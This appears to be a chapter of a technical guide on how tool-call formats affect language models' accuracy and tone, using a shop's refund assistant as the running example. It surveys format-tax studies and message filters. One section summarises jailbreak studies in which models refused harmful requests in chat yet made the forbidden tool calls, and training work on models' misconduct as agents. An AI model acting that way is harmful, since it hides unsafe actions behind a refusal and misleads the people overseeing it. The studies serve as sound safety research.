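Forcing the model to make a tool call in every response can reduce stranded replies, but it can also make the answers worse. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on hard maths problems fell from 60% to 10% when Fan required it to submit its answers through a tool. Other experiments with required formats have found smaller losses, no loss, or gains. The outcome depends on the model, how elaborate the format is, and especially whether the model can reason before filling it in.

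Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, define the loss as a subtraction:

format tax = performance in free text − performance in the required format

If a model answers 80% of questions correctly in free text and 74% in JSON, the format tax is 6 percentage points. A negative tax means the format helped. The same measure works for prose if performance is scored by writing quality.

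The current debate began when Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that required formats lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks. One of their worst results came from using JSON mode, an API setting that guarantees valid JSON, on a puzzle about the last letters of words. GPT-3.5 Turbo did badly because it put the `answer` field before the `reason` field in every response, and so answered before working anything out. JSON mode sometimes improved accuracy on classification tasks, such as picking a diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases.

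### Asking for a format and enforcing it

An operator can ask for a format in the prompt. The software can also enforce the format while the model writes, usually through constrained decoding. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Constrained decoding sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero, then rescales the others so that they add up to one. As a formula:

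*q*(*x* | *s*) = *p*(*x* | *s*) · *v*(*x*, *s*) ÷ Σ *p*(*y* | *s*) · *v*(*y*, *s*)

Here *s* is the text so far, *x* is a possible next token, and *p* is the model's own probability for it. The value of *v* is 1 if the format allows the token and 0 if it doesn't. The sum runs over every possible next token *y*, and *q* is the probability the software uses.

Suppose the refund assistant's message tool had a `status` label that could only be `normal` or `proactive`, each a single token. If the model assigned 15% probability to `normal`, 5% to `proactive` and 80% to words the format doesn't allow, constrained decoding would raise `normal` to 75% and `proactive` to 25%. The format allows almost any words in the `text` field, where the main restriction is that quotation marks and line breaks must be escaped for JSON.

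Constrained decoding works one token at a time without comparing whole answers, so it can steer the model into a valid opening that leads to a poor answer. Several research groups have therefore tried to sample complete outputs in proportion to the model's own probabilities, excluding only the invalid ones. Doing this exactly takes too much computation, so their methods approximate it. These methods would help most if enforcement caused most of the format tax. Lee and colleagues tested whether it does by separately measuring the effects of requesting a format and of enforcing it.

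### Losses on maths, science and logic

Lee and colleagues tested ten models in four formats: JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Six were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. The other four were available only through their developers' APIs. The reasoning tasks were 500 competition maths problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles.

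Each model answered in free text, then in each of four formats, with and without constrained decoding. For the six open-weight models, this produced 144 comparisons with free text across three tasks. Accuracy fell significantly in 72 of them and rose significantly in four. At the threshold the researchers used, chance alone would produce about seven significant results, so the pattern is clearly not due to chance. Accuracy fell significantly in 40 of the 48 maths comparisons and 26 of the 48 logic comparisons. Most of the differences in science were too small to distinguish from chance.

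The table shows each model's accuracy averaged over the three tasks, with the changes in percentage points averaged over the formats.

| Model | Free text | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
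| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

For the open-weight models, most of the loss in accuracy came from asking for a format in the prompt. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when the software also enforced it, so the request accounts for 4.2 of the 5.8 points lost. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a significant effect of some kind, and in 36 of those the effect was already present without enforcement. Most of the loss remained when the prompt included examples or a fuller description of the format.

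Enforcement also raised the share of valid outputs from the open-weight models from 56% to 92%. The accuracy scores don't reflect this gain, because they count a correct answer even if the format is broken. In a working assistant, a malformed call to the message tool could leave the customer with no reply, so an operator may reasonably accept a small loss of accuracy to get more valid calls.

Enforcing the format may do more harm on other tasks. Schall and de Melo tested 11 models in *The Hidden Cost of Structure* and found that constrained decoding often made instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests as assistants are, worse at generation tasks. Base models, which haven't had that training, often improved.

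A change in length may explain part of the format tax. In Lee and colleagues' data, 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the same model's free-text answers, and the median change across all pairs was a reduction of 162 tokens. Correct answers were most likely to turn wrong when the length changed a lot in either direction, and least likely when it stayed about the same. A shorter answer leaves less room to work through the problem, which would hurt most in maths. However, the researchers sampled each answer only once, at a setting where a model's answers vary between runs, so some answers would also have changed between two free-text runs.

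Three of the four closed models, GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. The fourth, the older GPT-5 nano, lost more. GPT-5.4 nano also did very badly when the software enforced formats other than JSON. With XML, it often filled the answer field with a placeholder, such as a promise to solve the problem, and its maths accuracy fell by 59 points. With JSON, the format that matters for most tool calls, its results stayed close to its free-text results. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models hold up better because they were trained specifically on structured output or for some other reason, since their developers don't publish the details.

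Some of the gains came from a reasoning field in the required format, which the model had to fill in before answering. This is useful to know when designing tools. On the logic puzzles, 16% of OLMo 3.1 32B's free-text responses were guesses with no reasoning. In those cases, the format made the model do the reasoning it had been skipping.

Lee and colleagues also tested two ways of separating the reasoning from the formatting. In two-pass generation, the model first answers in free text, without any mention of a format, and a second call puts that answer into the format. Compared with a single formatted answer, this raised accuracy by an average of 6.8 points, significantly improving it in 42 of 72 combinations and worsening it in two. With extended thinking, the model writes hidden reasoning before its visible answer in a single call. This raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points and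 significantly improved 43 combinations, but worsened 11.

Two-pass generation roughly doubles the number of tokens and adds a model call. Qwen3-8B scored about 7 points higher on the science questions with two passes than with free text, so the second call probably corrected some answers as it reformatted them.

### Losses in prose

For the writing test, Lee and colleagues asked five models to complete 500 open-ended writing tasks in either ordinary text or LaTeX. LaTeX, a markup language common in scientific publishing, mixes the words with commands for headings, emphasis and layout. Another model, GPT-5.2, scored the quality of the writing.

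A judge might mark a document down because the commands make it ugly to read, so the judge also scored the prose with the markup stripped out. The scores barely changed, so the models had written worse prose than they did in free text. The table gives the stripped-prose scores for four of the models, with changes relative to free text.

| Model | Free text | LaTeX in one pass | LaTeX in two passes | Free text, with thinking | LaTeX in one pass, with thinking |
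|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 56.7 | −7.8 | −0.9 | 56.6 | −9.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.5 | −10.1 | −2.5 | 54.2 | −9.0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 32.4 | −5.6 | −4.2 | 35.6 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.7 | −4.0 | −0.5 | 71.1 | −6.4 |

The fifth model lost the most, 16.1 points, and two-pass generation reduced that loss to 6.9. Two-pass generation worked well for GPT-5 nano and both Qwen models but did little for SmolLM3-3B, the smallest of the four in the table. A weak model may damage the text while reformatting it.

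Extended thinking closed the gap in maths but not in prose. With thinking, GPT-5 nano's free-text score rose from 61.7 to 71.1, while its LaTeX prose scored 64.7. That is better than its free text without thinking, so the 6.4-point gap shows only when both formats are compared with thinking on. A plausible reason is that a maths answer is settled once the reasoning is done, so the model only has to copy it out. With an essay, the model still has to choose most of the words while writing in the required format.

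This test comes closest to measuring style, but the judge scored general writing quality, so the results don't show whether the prose became colder, stiffer or just less well organised. The format also differs from a message tool's. LaTeX commands run all through a document, whereas the `text` argument of `send_message` holds uninterrupted sentences with a few characters of JSON around them. Lee and colleagues didn't run the writing test with JSON. Their finding that newer closed models escape the format tax comes only from the reasoning tasks, so it may not apply to those models' prose.

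There is some evidence that serialization formats such as JSON affect word choice. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) describes a test using requests that have many equally good answers, such as "Name a tree". Models already tend to agree on these, and "oak" made up 94% of the trees. When the prompt asked for a serialization format instead of prose, the answers became even more alike. Their average surprisal, a measure of how unusual an answer is, fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. Only six of the 44 models changed measurably when assessed individually, but all six moved towards the most common answer, and the most distinctive models moved furthest. An operator who has given an assistant an unusual voice might therefore want to check that it keeps that voice when replying through a tool call. However, the test used single words, which are very different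 from conversational messages.

### Room to reason before the call

Fan's study is more directly about tools. GPT-4o-mini used 752 tokens when it answered the maths problems in free text, but 328 when the API forced a tool call. It wrote only the arguments of the call, with no reasoning beforehand. JSON mode, which required valid JSON but no particular fields, was much less harmful. Accuracy was 51%, compared with 60% for free text, and the test could not rule out chance as the cause of the difference.

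When GPT-4o-mini could reason in one round and call the tool in the next, it scored 59%. Claude Haiku 4.5, which could write text before its tool call in the same response, scored 88%, compared with 87% in free text. Fan reports the forced-call result only for GPT-4o-mini, so the study doesn't show how much Haiku's score would drop under the same setting. The two-round result is still strong evidence that GPT-4o-mini's forced-call score was lower mostly because the model couldn't reason first, since the two-round version also ended in a tool call.

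Fan then varied how much the format required. The simplest version had only an answer field. The next added a reasoning field. The most elaborate took 1,774 characters to describe and required a restatement of the problem, a list of known values, a strategy, possible pitfalls and a check of every step. The table shows accuracy on the maths problems, averaged over three runs.

| Required output | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
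|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 86.0% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
| Answer only | 89.7% | 17.0% | 53.7% |
| Reasoning, then answer | 90.3% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
| Approach, steps, then answer | 86.0% | 54.3% | 47.1% |
| Full analysis in many fields | 55.3% | 42.3% | 36.3% |

With one reasoning field, all three models scored about as well as they did in free text, or better. Without it, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 17%, which Fan attributes to the loss of its step-by-step working. That doesn't explain why GPT-4o-mini and Haiku did so much better with the same answer-only format. Prompt length alone doesn't explain the losses under the elaborate format. In separate runs, Haiku scored 81% when a prompt asked for nearly the same analysis in ordinary prose and 53% when it asked for the analysis in JSON.

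Much of Haiku's loss came from hitting the token cap. Fan capped each response at 2,048 tokens, and 49 of Haiku's 100 elaborate JSON responses hit that cap. Of those, 45 were wrong. Raising the cap to 8,192 tokens lifted Haiku's accuracy from 52.5% to 84.0%, about 5 points below free text. An operator who saw only the 52.5% figure might blame JSON for a loss caused mostly by the harness's token cap. None of GPT-4o-mini's responses hit the cap, and raising it improved accuracy only from 34% to 36%.

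Fan thinks reasoning and formatting compete for a model's limited capacity, so formatting lowers the scores of models near the limit of their ability but not those of stronger ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared to confirm this by scoring about 89% in both free text and the elaborate JSON. But when Fan later repeated one of the elaborate-JSON tests, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of the original 93%, while its results in the other formats stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the service that runs the model and keeps the original figure. That may be right, but a drop in only the most demanding format is also what we would expect if the format itself lowered scores.

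The evidence from a stronger model is inconclusive. On 133 problems from the AIME, a difficult American maths competition, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON. It solved ten problems only in free text and three only in JSON. If the format made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 9% of the time (p = 0.092). The gap on a set of science questions was similar and could also be due to chance. Combining the two sets gave a statistically significant result, but Fan labels that analysis exploratory, and the result is no longer significant when a third benchmark is added. With extended thinking, Opus's JSON score on the AIME problems rose to 94.7%.

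The study also measured its largest effects on a sample of only 100 maths problems, ran several of its comparisons on other subjects just once, and didn't test constrained decoding with a strict schema.

### An experiment that found almost no effect

In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), by contrast, found that the format had no causal effect on GPT-4o's answers in 43 of 48 scenarios. They were responding partly to a dispute over Tam and colleagues' study. Will Kurt had argued that the study's free-text and structured prompts weren't comparable, and structured output had done better in his own tests on the same datasets.

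To make a fair comparison, Yuan and colleagues asked for the same two components, reasoning and an answer, in free text, JSON, XML and YAML. They also varied the instructions, for example by asking the model to act as a chef or a detective. They then tested whether either change affected the number of correct answers. The word "causal" refers to these controlled changes and to a further test for cases where both format and instructions mattered.

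The count of 48 covers only 24 combinations of dataset and format (eight datasets and three formats), each judged at two thresholds of significance. At the stricter threshold, the format had an effect in two combinations. JSON lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 96.5% on a task about tracking swapped objects, and YAML raised it from 94.0% to 97.7% on the last-letter puzzle. At the looser threshold, a loss on a programming task was also significant.

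These tests could also have missed a real effect. One dataset had only 40 questions, so even an 8-point difference in accuracy (33% in JSON, 25% in free text) wasn't significant. On several other datasets, GPT-4o got about 95% or more right in free text, which makes them poor tests of whether a format would hurt it on harder problems.

Still, the study fits Fan's results better than its headline numbers suggest. Every structured format that Yuan and colleagues used included a place for reasoning, much like Fan's second-lightest format, under which GPT-4o also did no worse. Yuan and colleagues found that smaller models were more sensitive to format, with an effect in 7 of 24 cases, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was consistently resistant. When they ran GPT-4o through function calling, the API feature behind most tool calls, the format affected only the last-letter puzzle, where it raised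 accuracy.

### Choosing tools in plain language

Even if the format doesn't harm the answer, it could affect whether the model picks the right tool. *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) replaced ordinary tool calls with a plain-text list. The model wrote a short thought, then listed the tools by name with YES or NO beside each. Software read the list and ran the chosen tools, and a later step produced the reply.

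Across ten models and 6,400 trials, the share of responses with exactly the right tools rose from 69.1% to 87.5%. Open-weight models gained 26.1 points on average and closed ones 10.6. GPT-5 rose from 85.9% to 92.2%. The two test settings were a mental health assistant and a customer service assistant for a music venue, which is close to the refund example.

The improvement can't all be credited to dropping JSON. The new method also told the model to think first, made it consider every tool in turn, and separated the choice of tools from the reply, any of which could help on its own. The 6,400 trials used only 32 different user messages, repeated across models, prompts and runs, so the result may not carry over to other conversations.

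The experiment measured only the choice of tools after a single user message, and the tools took no arguments. A message tool consists almost entirely of its argument, the text of the message, and the study did not measure the quality of such text. The results do suggest that some calls are missed because the model fails to choose the tool, and an explicit question such as "Does the customer need a message now?" might reduce these misses. Johnson and colleagues point out that their method needs at least two model calls, even when no tool is necessary.

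### A message tool with one field

The `send_message` tool in the refund example has one text field, so the model doesn't have to divide its message into parts. This format is much simpler than the ones that caused the largest losses. On this evidence, a capable model with room to reason should lose little or no accuracy by putting a finished answer into the tool.

That room matters more for some questions than for others. The customer asking about order 4417 needs two facts that are already in the order record. But suppose a customer bought items costing £60, £40 and £30 with a 20% discount on orders over £100, and now wants to return the £40 item. She paid £104. The items she is keeping cost £90, too little to qualify for the discount, so under the shop's rules she gets back £14. A hasty answer would be £32, the item's discounted price.

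When an assistant replies only through a message tool, the model can calculate a refund in private text and then send "We'll refund £14," with a sentence explaining why. To make delivery reliable, the API can be set to force an immediate tool call. If the tool has only one field and the model has no hidden reasoning, the model must then either lengthen the message with the whole calculation or give an amount it hasn't calculated, which may be wrong.

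An operator who needs to force the tool call can add a reasoning field, as MemGPT did with its `thinking` argument and UserBench with `thought`. The field has to come before the message. Otherwise the model will write the message before reasoning about it, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did with its answers. A reasoning model that thinks before the call may not need the field.

The model can also use private text for two-pass generation, drafting the reply there and then putting it in the tool. This resembles the procedure that worked for Lee and colleagues, but their first prompt didn't mention the format. A tool-only assistant has the tool's definition and the rule about using it in its prompt from the start, and for the open-weight models, the format request alone caused most of the loss. To match the procedure more closely, a harness could make the first call without the message tool and add the tool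 for the second. That would add an extra call to every reply. It differs from having a second model reword a message, because the second pass is supposed to leave the wording unchanged.

Neither Lee and colleagues nor Fan measured conversational replies sent through a message tool. Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to function calling, where the format is part of doing the task correctly, not just presentation. Fan tested tool calls, but only on maths problems with one correct answer. The evidence on accuracy therefore comes from related tasks, and the evidence on prose comes from a format much more intrusive than a message tool.

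An operator could test this directly by running the same customer conversations with direct replies and with the message tool, then removing the JSON and having people compare the messages without knowing which was which. In the Opus test, 133 problems weren't enough to establish a difference of 5 points, so a trial with a few dozen conversations could easily miss one.

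## Why tone is harder to steer inside a tool call

A message can be accurate and still have the wrong tone. "Refund approved 03/03. £38. ETA 10/03" gives the customer every fact about order 4417, but it reads like a line from the shop's database. Ronacher wrote in November 2025 that it was "surprisingly hard to steer the wording and tone" of his agent's output tool, compared with showing users the ordinary text from the main loop. He could not say why, but thought the cause probably had to do with how developers train the models.

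Ronacher is describing one team's experience, and he doesn't quote any of the messages, list the instructions he tried or report how often the tone went wrong. In the same post he calls testing the hardest problem in building agents and says that no solution had convinced his team, so he may have had no figures. His tool also sent emails, so part of what he noticed could be the difference between an email and a chat reply, a difference that would appear with or without a tool call.

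Other builders have said little about this problem. In an early copy of the Hacker News discussion of Ronacher's post, which has 58 comments, nobody confirms or disputes his claim about tone, although many of the commenters build agents. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality* advises operators to define tone and level of detail in the system instructions, which it says helps control style "across all interactions". If that holds for tool arguments, Ronacher's problem shouldn't arise. The leaked prompt for `SendUserMessage` puts rules about length and form of address beside the tool itself. That would be a sensible precaution against the problem, but it doesn't show that the tool's developers had run into it.

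### Possible explanations

Developers may have trained models on very few tool calls that contain conversational prose. Most tool-call arguments are search queries, file paths or code, while conversation appears in direct replies. In OpenAI's gpt-oss format, for example, a call to `send_message` would usually go in the `commentary` channel with other tool calls, while ordinary answers go in `final`. If this explanation is right, the difference in tone should appear in the first response of a conversation, vary between models, and shrink if a developer trains the model on message-tool transcripts.

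A model may also write in a terse or report-like register when it fills in a tool argument. The documentation for one tool, *message*, describes its `content` parameter only as the message to send, and gives the sample "Your analysis is complete. Found 42 items matching the criteria." The second sentence has no subject, like a log entry. A sample in a manual isn't evidence of how models write, but a model may well have learned to expect this sort of text in an argument. If so, its errors in tone should consistently be towards short, flat notices, even when the operator has given no style rules. Presenting the argument to the model as speech should help.

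A third possible cause is distance, since an agent may make dozens of tool calls between reading the style rules and writing the message. If distance matters, violations should become more common as the number of steps grows. Distance can't explain Ronacher's comparison by itself, because a direct reply at the end of the same loop is just as far from the system prompt. But it might make another cause worse, for instance if the model's recent output consists almost entirely of terse tool-call arguments.

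Finally, the tool's description may conflict with the system prompt. Suppose the shop's system prompt asks for warmth, but the tool's description is "Sends a status notification to the customer." The model then has two descriptions of the message it is writing, and the one attached to the tool is "status notification." If this conflict is the cause, changing the tool's description should change the tone, and the problem should largely disappear when the two texts agree.

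### Rules written into tool arguments

The nearest test of style rules in a tool comes from Skripko (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models*. The benchmark, IFEval-FC, has 750 cases. In each one, the model gets a single function and a user's request that requires it. The description of one text parameter contains a rule that software can check, such as the number of sentences or a word to include. The best model scored about 80%. These are the results for the rules closest to a style guide:

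| Rule | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 94% | 96% | 82% |
| Number of sentences | 84% | 86% | 82% |
| Words to include or avoid | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| Number of commas | 52% | 78% | 56% |
| Text enclosed in quotation marks | 70% | 62% | 88% |

The first three rows may somewhat reassure operators, since models mostly followed rules on length and vocabulary when these were placed in a parameter's description. The scores probably understate how well models would follow ordinary rules, because Skripko removed the easiest rule types and any task on which the models easily got every request right.

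However, the benchmark doesn't test whether the model follows the same rules in a direct reply. A model that miscounts commas in a tool argument may miscount them everywhere. The rules also don't cover warmth or formality, which software can't check by counting.

### Behaviour in text and in tool calls

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) directly compared models' text with their tool calls in *Mind the GAP*, but they studied safety rather than tone. They gave six frontier models jailbreak requests, which try to get round a model's restrictions, in fields such as medicine, finance and law. In some runs the model refused the request in its closing text after it had already attempted the forbidden action through tool calls. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool.

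The same experiment also suggests that models still take the system prompt into account once they start a tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira tried a neutral prompt, one with safety rules and one that encouraged tool use. Changing the prompt moved the share of runs with no forbidden call by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and by 57 for the most sensitive.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, built matched sets of requests, so that the same harmful aim appeared once in plain chat and again with tools available. They measured:

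divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call ÷ requests refused in chat

Five open-weight models made unsafe tool calls for 10% to 52% of the harmful requests they had refused in chat. Qwen3-14B had the highest rate, although it refused 75% of the harmful requests in chat. Safety reminders in the system prompt reduced the divergence between chat and tool behavior from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B and from 63% to 39% for Qwen, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral 7B. Some of the divergence may come from wording, because the tool versions of the requests named specific tools and the chat versions didn't.

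Gupta and colleagues also identified a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing, and found that it was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring it to the level seen in chat prevented some of the unsafe calls, mostly because the model then made no call.

These experiments make it plausible that a manner learned in chat carries over only partly to tool calls. They don't show this for tone, because refusing is a decision about whether to act, while tone concerns how a message is worded.

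Some evidence suggests that training causes gaps like these. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic trained Claude 4 to behave harmlessly almost entirely on chats without tools. They blame this for much of the model's bad conduct in tests where it acted as an agent. When they added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to the chat exercises, a model improved faster on those tests, by a small but significant margin, even though it never needed the tools.

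Other results from the same work, however, show that lessons from chat can carry over to tool use. Training on three million tokens of chat transcripts, in which the model advised users on ethical dilemmas, improved its conduct as an agent as much as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. In a separate experiment by Anthropic, training on single-turn conversations also carried over to agents with tools, after the model had gone through an additional training stage. A tone learned in chat might therefore transfer well if the developer teaches it in the right way.

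*Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) describes a tool problem that Ronacher found in July 2026 and again attributed to training. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 added invented fields such as `requireUnique` to calls to the file-editing tool in Pi, a harness for coding agents. Older Claude models didn't do this. He guesses that Anthropic trains its newer models in Claude Code or something similar, whose editing tool has a different layout and whose software silently repairs malformed calls. The models would then learn that tool's layout too well and not be penalized for small errors.

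The bug fits the training explanation and, to some extent, the one about distance. Ronacher couldn't reproduce it with a fresh request, but when he continued one user's long session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. It is weaker evidence about prose, because in the failed calls he inspected, the replacement text was correct and only the surrounding fields were wrong. He also thinks Claude writes a simple text argument almost as plain text and uses JSON only for nested ones. If so, `send_message` would be among the easier tools for it to fill in.

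If models write less well inside tool calls, they should do better when they write the call as an ordinary reply. Taheri, Naaman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling*, tested this with small models and found gains in nearly every comparison. On one set of tasks, Qwen3-4B chose and filled in functions correctly 94.1% of the time with their method and 88.6% with native tool calls. But their method also gives this task to a separate model with its own prompt. Describing the tools in ordinary text without that separation gave Qwen3-4B 88.7%, almost the same as native calls, so most of its gain probably came from the separation. The plainer format did help Phi-4 Mini, which rose from 9.5% to 41.9%. All of these scores measure whether calls are correct, not how a message reads.

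### Remedies in a worked prompt

The cheapest remedy is to put the style rules in the description of the parameter that holds the message. For the shop, the definition might become:

```json
{
  "name": "send_message",
  "description": "Speaks to the customer, who reads nothing else you write.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "text": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "What a friendly shop assistant would say at the counter. Two or three full sentences. Say 'refund', never 'credit reversal'. No bullet points or exclamation marks. Examples: 'Your lamp left our warehouse this morning. It should be with you by Friday.' / 'I'm sorry, I can't find that order. Could you check the number in your confirmation email?'"
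      }
    },
    "required": ["text"]
  }
}
```

The opening words present the argument as speech, to counter the report-like register. The rules on length and vocabulary are the best supported, by Skripko's results, but there are no comparable results for "friendly". The system prompt should use the same wording so that the model gets only one set of rules.

ServiceTitan's *tone and trust*, a software company's guidance for messages written by agents, likewise sets explicit defaults for each kind of reader rather than offering a general style to imitate. It warns that a phrase which reads well once can sound glib when a model repeats it across thousands of messages. The two examples in the description carry that risk. They show the model a finished message, which a list of adjectives can't do, but the model may copy their wording and tell half the shop's customers that something "should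 be with you by Friday". Several examples on different subjects would reduce the copying, though their effect on tone in a tool call appears to be untested.

Style rules also need a rank among the model's other instructions. The prompt in *PersonaFactory* (2026), a system that matches response styles to users, puts the user's explicit requests first, then accuracy and safety, then style. It forbids the model to invent facts to suit the style. For the shop, that would rule out a warm but unfounded promise that the £38 will arrive tomorrow. *Speak for Me* (2026), an agent that talks on a user's behalf in meetings, uses a separate component to word each remark and return it in a JSON field called `utterance`. That component's instructions put natural dialogue above conveying the content exactly, so a shop would want the order used in *PersonaFactory* instead.

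The harness can repeat the rules shortly before the model writes, in the result of the preceding tool call:

```json
{
  "order_id": "4417",
  "refund": "£38",
  "approved": "3 March",
  "due_by": "10 March",
  "reminder": "If you now speak to the customer, use two or three friendly, full sentences and leave out internal checks."
}
```

*PersonaFactory* appends its style section to the system prompt on every turn. That works for a chat, but one turn of an agent can contain hundreds of tool calls, so the rules would still be far back in the context by the later calls. Changing the system prompt partway through would also throw away the cache, the stored work that saves the model from processing the whole prompt again, so Ronacher keeps his mostly fixed.

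Builders report that reminders in tool results help with problems other than tone. *using tool outputs to direct agents* (2026) describes a security agent that sometimes needed more than its system prompt to keep going, and its behaviour depended heavily on what its tools returned. A commenter on Ronacher's post uses reminders to restate key points in long sessions. Neither source gives measurements or mentions tone. In the gpt-oss format, tool output ranks near the bottom when instructions conflict, so a reminder should repeat the system prompt's rules rather than add new ones.

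If tone is harder to steer because the model is writing prose as a tool-call argument, drafting the reply in private text first should also help, because it settles the wording before the call. Skripko's results for Opus 4.1 weakly support this. With thinking switched on, a simple average of its scores across 15 types of rule rose from 67% to 72%, although scores fell for some types, including quotation marks. Lee and colleagues' two-pass method recovered most of the prose quality that the stronger models lost when writing in LaTeX. Their task is more similar to this one, but LaTeX is no closer to the format of a tool call. Drafting also adds a risk that the model will stop once it has written the answer and never send it.

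Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, addresses the suspected cause most directly. The shop would train the model on transcripts in which the `text` argument already has the right tone. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of examples matters a lot. Training on about 10,000 transcripts of a model behaving well reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, but misconduct fell to about 3% when they generated the transcripts with extra instructions in the system prompt and removed those instructions before training. An operator could do the same with a long style guide, so that the model writes in that style without the guide in its prompt. It is unknown whether the method works as well for warmth as for ethics, and the operator would have to repeat the training after changing models.

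Ronacher's attempt to correct the tone with a second model after the call didn't work well.

### An experiment to settle the question

Ronacher says that tone is harder to steer in the tool. To test this, an experiment has to change the style rules and measure how much the text changes in direct replies and in tool messages. A blind comparison of the two would show only whether they differ in tone.

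The researcher would first record a set of customer questions with the lookups already done, including order 4417. The same model then finishes each one under two delivery rules, as a direct reply or through `send_message`, and two style rules, neutral or warm. The histories should contain no earlier messages to the customer, since the model might imitate their format. Blind raters then score the warmth of each text from 1 to 7. The quantity of interest is:

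steering gap = (warm − neutral, direct replies) − (warm − neutral, tool messages)

Suppose direct replies average 3.0 under the neutral rule and 5.5 under the warm one, while tool messages average 2.8 and 4.0. The warm rule then raises direct replies by 2.5 points and tool messages by only 1.2, a gap of 1.3, and Ronacher is right for this model. If tool messages instead averaged 2.0 and 4.5, they would be colder than direct replies under both rules but just as easy to steer, and the shop could ask for more warmth.

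A program should also count violations of the checkable rules, such as a fourth sentence, an exclamation mark or the words "credit reversal". If 10% of direct replies and 15% of tool messages break a rule, the researcher needs about 680 independent messages of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. Asking 20 questions 34 times each wouldn't provide 680 independent messages, because answers to the same question resemble each other. Stranded replies need a separate count, or a model that sends only its easiest messages through the tool would look better than it is.

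Further versions could distinguish between the explanations:

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Little training on prose in arguments | Fine-tune the model on message-tool transcripts about other subjects | The gap shrinks with the same prompt |
| A report-like register | Present the argument as speech in one version and as a notification in another | Tool messages are short and flat without style rules, and the speech version is less so |
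| Distance from the style rules | Put 1, 10 or 50 tool calls before the reply | The gap grows with the number of calls |
| A conflicting tool description | Remove all hints of style from the description, or copy the system prompt's rules into it | The gap nearly disappears |

The versions that test distance also need direct replies after 10 and 50 calls. If direct replies and tool messages drift from the style rules at the same rate, long tasks are the problem, and dropping the message tool would not help the shop.

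## How messages are checked, rewritten or rejected before delivery

When the model calls `send_message`, the harness receives the whole text before the customer sees any of it, so it can still correct mistakes the model made despite its instructions. A filter can deliver the message, edit it, return it to the model with a reason, or hold it for a member of staff. Returning it works well for faults that a program can state exactly, such as a missing field or a fourth sentence when the limit is three. Condescension and flattery are harder to handle because a person or another model has to recognise them first.

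### The filter step by step

The shop's filter could work like this:

```
for each message the model submits:
    faults = fixed_rules(message) + judge(message, conversation)

    if the judge gave no usable answer:
        hold the message for a person
    else if there are no faults:
        deliver it and return "delivered"
    else if code can safely correct every fault:
        correct them, run both checks again, deliver if clean
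    else if any fault needs a person's decision:
        hold the message for a person
    else if the model has resubmitted fewer than 2 times:
        return "rejected", with every broken rule and its fix
    else if only minor style faults remain:
        deliver it and log the faults
    else:
        send the customer a fixed notice, hold the message for a person
```

The fixed rules are ordinary code that counts sentences, searches for banned phrases, checks links against a list of the shop's web addresses, and looks for patterns such as card numbers. The judge is either a classifier (a small model trained to sort text into categories) or a general language model with the style guide in its prompt.

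Both checks run on every message, even one that has already broken a fixed rule. Skipping the judge then would save little, because most messages pass the rules and need the judge anyway. It would also waste retries, since the model might shorten its message and then have it rejected again for rudeness.

If the judge times out or returns something unreadable, the filter above holds the message. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) calls this pattern a fail-safe union. Each check can make the outcome stricter but not looser, and a check that gives no answer counts as a warning. The paper mentions a hackathon system that recorded an unreachable judge as a "yes". Holding every message during an outage could do more harm than the judge prevents, so the paper also describes a version in which the fixed rules decide alone. The shop might use that version for a judge that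 checks tone and the strict version for one that checks for personal data.

The filter should also report to the model whether the message was delivered, edited or held. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of rules for building harnesses, requires every tool call to have exactly one result. If the filter holds a message but returns "delivered", the model may refer in its next message to something the customer never read. If the filter edits a message, the result should include the text the customer received.

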